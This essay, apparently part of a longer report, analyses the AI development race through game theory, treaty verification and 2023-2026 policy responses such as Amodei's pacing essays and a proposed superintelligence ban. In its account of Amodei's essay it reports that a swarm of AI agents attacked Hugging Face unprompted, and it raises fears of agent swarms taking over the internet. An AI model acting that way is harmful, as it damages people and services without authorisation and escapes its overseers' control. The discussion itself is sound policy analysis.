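If Lab B is careful, Lab A now does best by being careful too. But if Lab B races, Lab A still does better by racing, because the danger is there anyway and A doesn't want to fall behind as well. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each hunter will wait for the stag if the others do, but one who expects the others to leave does better to catch a hare alone. Cooperation is in everyone's interest, but each needs assurance that the others will cooperate.

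The more dangerous a lab thinks racing is, the less assurance it needs that its rival will be careful. With these scores, it should be careful if the chance that its rival will be careful is more than (1 − *p*)/3*p*, where *p* is the risk of disaster. If that risk is 30%, the lab has to be about 78% confident in its rival. At 40% it needs to be 50% confident, and at 70% only about 14%. If the risk is below 25%, even certainty that the rival will be careful is not enough.

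The scores are invented, so the exact thresholds mean little, but the example shows how persuasion and verification could work together. Convincing labs that the risk is high can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and further persuasion then reduces how much they need to trust each other. Inspections can supply some of that trust. If the labs still thought the risk was small, inspections wouldn't be enough, and only a penalty would stop them from racing.

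### Is it a race at all?

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, made a stronger claim in "AI Is Not an Arms Race", an essay for *Time* in May 2023. She argued that the winner of a race to advanced AI might be the AI itself, so rushing could be the losing move even for a selfish competitor. She compared such a race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but someone might sprint because they think another person is about to, and break the ice under them all.

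The table above leaves out part of her point. It assumes that a second racer adds no danger, but a second sprinter on thin ice does. Suppose each racing lab brings its own separate 60% chance of disaster. If only Lab B races, the chance of avoiding disaster is 40%, and a careful Lab A has an expected score of 0.4. If A races too, that chance falls to 16%, and A's expected score falls to 0.32. A should hold back even though B is racing. With the same scores, this is true whenever each lab's separate risk is above one half. A lab that sees the danger accurately would then have reason to hold back even without a treaty or trust in its rival.

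But labs disagree about the danger, and one optimistic lab can be enough to start a race that a more worried lab then joins. Suppose Lab A puts *p* at 40% and Lab B puts it at 10%. B expects 3.6 from racing alone and 3 if both labs are careful, so it races. A anticipates this and, by its own estimate, will get 1.2 if it races and 0.6 if it doesn't. So A races too, even though it believes the chance of disaster is 40%.

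Labs may also disagree about who can race safely. Tegmark told Albergotti that the companies were driving toward a cliff with a lot of money just over the edge, in fog so thick that nobody knew where the edge was. He said many of them thought that when they reached it, they would gain enough power to turn around and stop everyone behind them. A lab that believes this may agree that the race is suicidal for others, and may even think that winning is the responsible thing.

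Grace's argument is therefore better as advice than as a description of how labs will behave. Tegmark's public campaign could change behavior by raising the most optimistic labs' estimates of the risk, but it has to reach every lab capable of racing. If the campaign misses one, the others still need a way to restrain that lab.

### How much checking is enough?

Tegmark had thought about cheating on treaties before he proposed a pause. In a January 2021 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, while arguing for limits on autonomous weapons, he repeated advice from Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who helped persuade Richard Nixon to give up biological weapons. Meselson told him that a treaty does not need to catch every cheat, and that a 1% chance of catching one is usually enough. To explain why, Tegmark gave the example of a nuclear-armed state with a 5% chance of getting caught. The forbidden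 weapons would add little to its nuclear arsenal, while discovery would embarrass it and give its rival an excuse to build the same weapons as fast as possible.

That reasoning works only when cheating brings a small gain. In the original two-lab game, a lab gains 1 point by racing while the other is careful. If it had a 5% chance of getting caught, only a penalty of more than 20 points, five times the best score in the game, would deter it. A lab or state that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance would need an even larger penalty, or a much greater chance of detection.

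The ban on biological weapons is also an uncomfortable precedent because the Soviet Union ran a large secret program for years after signing it. Tegmark acknowledged that there had been cheating, but took comfort that no country had used the weapons. If building a superintelligence is itself the dangerous act, a secret program to build one would be a disaster even if its owners never meant to use it against anyone.

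AI's hardware may make it easier to check. Tegmark pointed out that the largest computing centers draw megawatts of power and are visible from space, and that very few companies make the chips. But he expected AI to need much less hardware eventually, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts. When Albergotti asked whether smaller models were an encouraging trend, Tegmark compared them to nuclear weapons that fit in a suitcase.

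## How far did the idea spread, and does it fit what AI companies do?

Tegmark's letter argued for a joint slowdown without naming Moloch. By July 2023, though, the name had spread from Alexander's blog through long podcasts to a British magazine about fashion, music and film.

### From podcasts to a culture magazine

The magazine *Dazed* published Waite's feature on the day Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* opened. The feature begins with the first test of a nuclear weapon, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, later said the explosion had reminded him of the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture in which a god persuades a prince that he has a duty to fight his own relatives. Waite suggests that Oppenheimer may have been justifying his work, or that he may have felt like a pawn in a game he did not control. Waite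 uses the second reading to introduce Moloch.

Waite draws on Alexander to explain the nuclear arms race, on Boeree for the example of the concert crowd and the hope of a way out, and on Tegmark for the link to AI. Waite suggests that each AI company may see itself as Oppenheimer racing the Nazis, the only one fit to build the technology, and neglect safety to get there first. Waite also describes a scene in which a general asks whether the test might destroy the world, and Oppenheimer puts the chance at "near zero". The physicists had done a calculation, but Waite notes that nobody can agree on the odds for AI.

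The history fits the metaphor less well than the film does. The Manhattan Project was originally justified by the rivalry with Germany, but it continued after Germany surrendered, about ten weeks before the first atomic bomb test. Fear of a competitor explains the project's start better than its completion. An AI company might also keep going if its rivals stopped.

Boeree had made the argument at a conference two months before the feature, in a talk with Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology. The events company Summit describes their subject as the "misaligned incentive structures" behind climate change, political polarization, nuclear proliferation and the race to AGI. This is Boeree's usual argument about Moloch, though Summit doesn't use the name. Her TED talk followed in November.

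By 2025, people discussing AI online were using the name "Moloch" without explaining it. Andy Mills, a journalist who interviewed Boeree for the podcast series *The Last Invention*, told her he kept seeing people in AI forums say "that's Moloch" and didn't know exactly what it was. After she explained it, Mills recognized the same pattern in journalism, where news outlets had chased clicks until careful reporting became a commercial risk.

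Two examples from September 2026 show how far the name had spread and how its meaning could change. In *El pacto de Moloch*, a Spanish newsletter, Arjona (2026) told readers that nobody was going to stop the AI race and that they should prepare. It opens with the Moloch of John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, a fallen angel who urges the others to attack heaven even if it destroys them. Arjona compares him to people who accelerate knowing there is a wall ahead. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute's *Visualizing Moloch*, a podcast episode with Tom Cozens, presented a short film about the AI race.

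These examples do not show that Boeree or Tegmark was responsible for the spread. Mills came across the name in forums whose members could have taken it directly from Alexander, and Arjona's opening comes from Milton. It is also hard to tell how many people the idea reached. The institute says more than 70,000 people receive its newsletter, but that figure doesn't measure how many listened to the episode.

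It is even harder to establish whether the idea changed anyone's mind. Waite gives an example of better evidence. More than 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, and Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that it was "very effective and left me greatly depressed". Four years later he signed the missile treaty with Gorbachev. The film may not have caused the treaty, but there is a record that it affected the president who signed it. No head of an AI company or a government seems to have said anything similar about Moloch.

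### Moloch or "race to the bottom"?

Waite uses both "Moloch" and "race to the bottom". The plainer phrase, "race to the bottom", was prominent when the argument reached policy in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom". Karpf (2026) accepted the phrase with "Yes, absolutely" in a hostile reply, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Nobody appears to have counted how often large newspapers use either term for the AI race, so it is unclear whether they dropped "Moloch" or never took it up.

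The name "Moloch" can add an explanation. In March 2023 Harris, Aza Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in the *New York Times* that social media algorithms had been humanity's first contact with AI, and that "Humanity lost." In the passage Waite quotes, they blame the AI. Tegmark made the same complaint but blamed Moloch, meaning the competition between social media companies, which explains why they used such algorithms.

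But a listener new to the name needs it explained, as Mills did, and may learn a different meaning, since Milton's Moloch wants a war while possibly nobody wants the result in Alexander's traps. "Race to the bottom" avoids this confusion, but it suggests companies and standards, so it fits the rats on their island less well. Kristian Rönn's term for harmful competitive pressure, the subject of Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025), fits the rats better, but it also names a demon and needs explaining.

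### Amodei asks for a slower race

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

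Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did. The second step required the whole industry, and Amodei noted that some of it would be legally difficult without government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

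This division is roughly what the Moloch account predicts. A company that lets evaluators in gives up some secrecy and staff time, but it can keep training models while they watch. Anthropic let evaluators in unilaterally and made the limits on speed depend on others. Still, a company that did not want to slow down might make the same offer.

His rivals responded within hours. In *Dario Is Right*, Grech (2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right." President Trump rejected the idea as a gift to China and called its premise a "sick conspiracy". Grech complained three days later that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the idea since.

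On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A voluntary pact of this kind would not have solved the problem in Alexander's fish-farming example. Tegmark offers a precedent involving some of the same people, the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which said that teams building AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Altman and Amodei both signed, according to Mills and colleagues, and Tegmark told the podcast that competition had since compromised nearly all of the principles.

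### What would count against the claim?

The claim that companies cannot slow down alone needs a test that it could fail. No conduct could count against it if we call a company trapped when it speeds up and, when it slows down, say it gave up only something that hardly hurt its competitive position.

One test is whether a leading company can hold back for a long time while its rivals press on, and still keep its staff, customers and investors. There is some evidence that it can hold back for a short time. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards. It did this the week before Amodei's essay, so it was not waiting for an agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel from November, says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks"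 of its lead for its mission. Yet Karpf describes Anthropic as the company that is winning. If both are right, the claim that a company "cannot slow down alone" is too strong. A company can be somewhat cautious and stay competitive, though nobody has shown that it could do so for a year.

Boeree and Amodei also make conflicting predictions about engineers. Boeree told Mills that some leaders would like more time for testing but fear losing engineers who want to work on the newest and best products. Amodei says that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". There may be engineers of both kinds, and whether caution makes a company lose talent or can help it compete depends on which kind is more common. Figures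 on who left which company, and why, would be better evidence than Boeree's or Amodei's impressions.

A second test is whether companies support rules that would bind all of them, including rules that put the leaders at a disadvantage. A company that wants to slow down but fears its rivals should welcome such rules, while a company that wants to protect its position should prefer an agreement that keeps everyone in their current places. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, suspect that the companies want to protect their positions, and call their request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse". Amodei's first essay lends some support to their suspicion, since he writes that coordinated pacing would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His second essay is better evidence of good faith, because in it he asks for laws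 requiring risk assessments and audits, and for a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development.

Karpf questions enforcement as well as motive. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. He also pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. A defender of the Moloch account could say that Anthropic needed the money to keep up, which may be true, but the same argument would excuse almost any decision that raises money.

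### A ban with prison terms

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill with much harsher rules. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), it would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and after that advanced systems would need approval before release. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

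The bill fits two different accounts of the race. Arjona says it is necessary because the people building AI cannot slow down on their own. According to TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026), the sponsors said in their announcement that it would stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. A large enough penalty would stop developers whether they are villains or are trapped by competition.

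The proposal shows that some politicians do not expect companies to stop by themselves, but it doesn't show that companies can't. The endorsements of a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who were both still working there at the time, are more informative. They may want to stop but expect the work to go on without them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, instead resigned in September and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Neither endorsing the proposal nor resigning slows a company much unless many colleagues join in.

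The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress. Even if it passed, it would bind American companies and leave the race with China to diplomacy. The companies' lobbying on it would be a fair test of their position. If they opposed every binding rule, that would suggest that they want to race, though opposing a 20-year prison term would prove little.

### Does talk of a race help to cause one?

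Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in a 2018 paper, "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage", that describing AI as a race could be dangerous even if nobody was yet racing. A government that hears its rivals are racing may start racing too, and may see safety work and cooperation as delays. Their concern was mainly the language of national advantage, but it also applies to the Moloch explanation if people take it to mean that the race is unavoidable.

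The stag hunt from Tegmark's "suicide race" shows how this could happen. With a 40% risk of disaster, a lab that thinks its rival is 60% likely to be careful expects 2.04 points from being careful and 1.92 from racing, so it is careful. If commentators convince it that nobody ever stops, and its estimate falls to 40%, it expects 1.56 points from being careful and 1.68 from racing. It then races, even though its rival may not have changed. If the lab put the risk below 25%, it would race whatever the commentators said.

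Cooperative language has not prevented a race either, as the Asilomar signatories ended up in one after promising to avoid it. Boeree also draws the opposite lesson from the metaphor. She told Mills that hawkish talk about China was making things worse, and that Americans and Chinese people should see the incentive trap as their common enemy. Each side should become more confident if it learns that the other would also like to stop. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators is a small public example of this working.

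The criticism is strongest against fatalism. An episode of Clearer Thinking with Malo Bourgon raises the question of whether resignation is part of the danger. Arjona's headline that nobody will stop the race could discourage the cooperation that might stop it. A warning that companies will race unless they get a binding agreement does not have this effect, because it gives people something to work for.

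### Would more competition be safer?

Accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, object to the remedy. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023) that companies should build AI as fast as they can, and that governments should not let the biggest of them use safety fears to form a protected cartel. On this view, many competing developers protect people better than a central authority does, because customers can leave a bad company and rivals can build defenses against a dangerous system. People can't leave a central authority, even if it is wrong or corrupt.

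Parts of this are hard to dismiss. Alexander's own solution was a superintelligence that suppresses all competition, which would be catastrophic if its values were bad. The philosopher William MacAskill, who favors preparing carefully for superintelligence, told Mills that an army of AI systems could be trained to obey one person, even in a coup. Delay also harms people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

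But customers can punish a company only for harm they notice and care about. Hugging Face was not a customer of the agents that attacked it, so it could not have protected itself by choosing a different supplier. Markets handle this kind of harm badly without liability or regulation, for the same reason that Steve's neighbors cannot make him filter his waste by refusing to buy his fish.

Competition may not last, either. MacAskill described how a company whose AI speeds up its own improvement could gain more technological power than the rest of the world combined. If that is possible, a race without limits could produce the concentration of power that accelerationists fear. Limits on how fast anyone can develop AI might keep more companies competing. But their effect would depend on who set them, and an agreement written by the leading companies would deserve Andreessen's suspicion as much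 as Hanley and Rao's.
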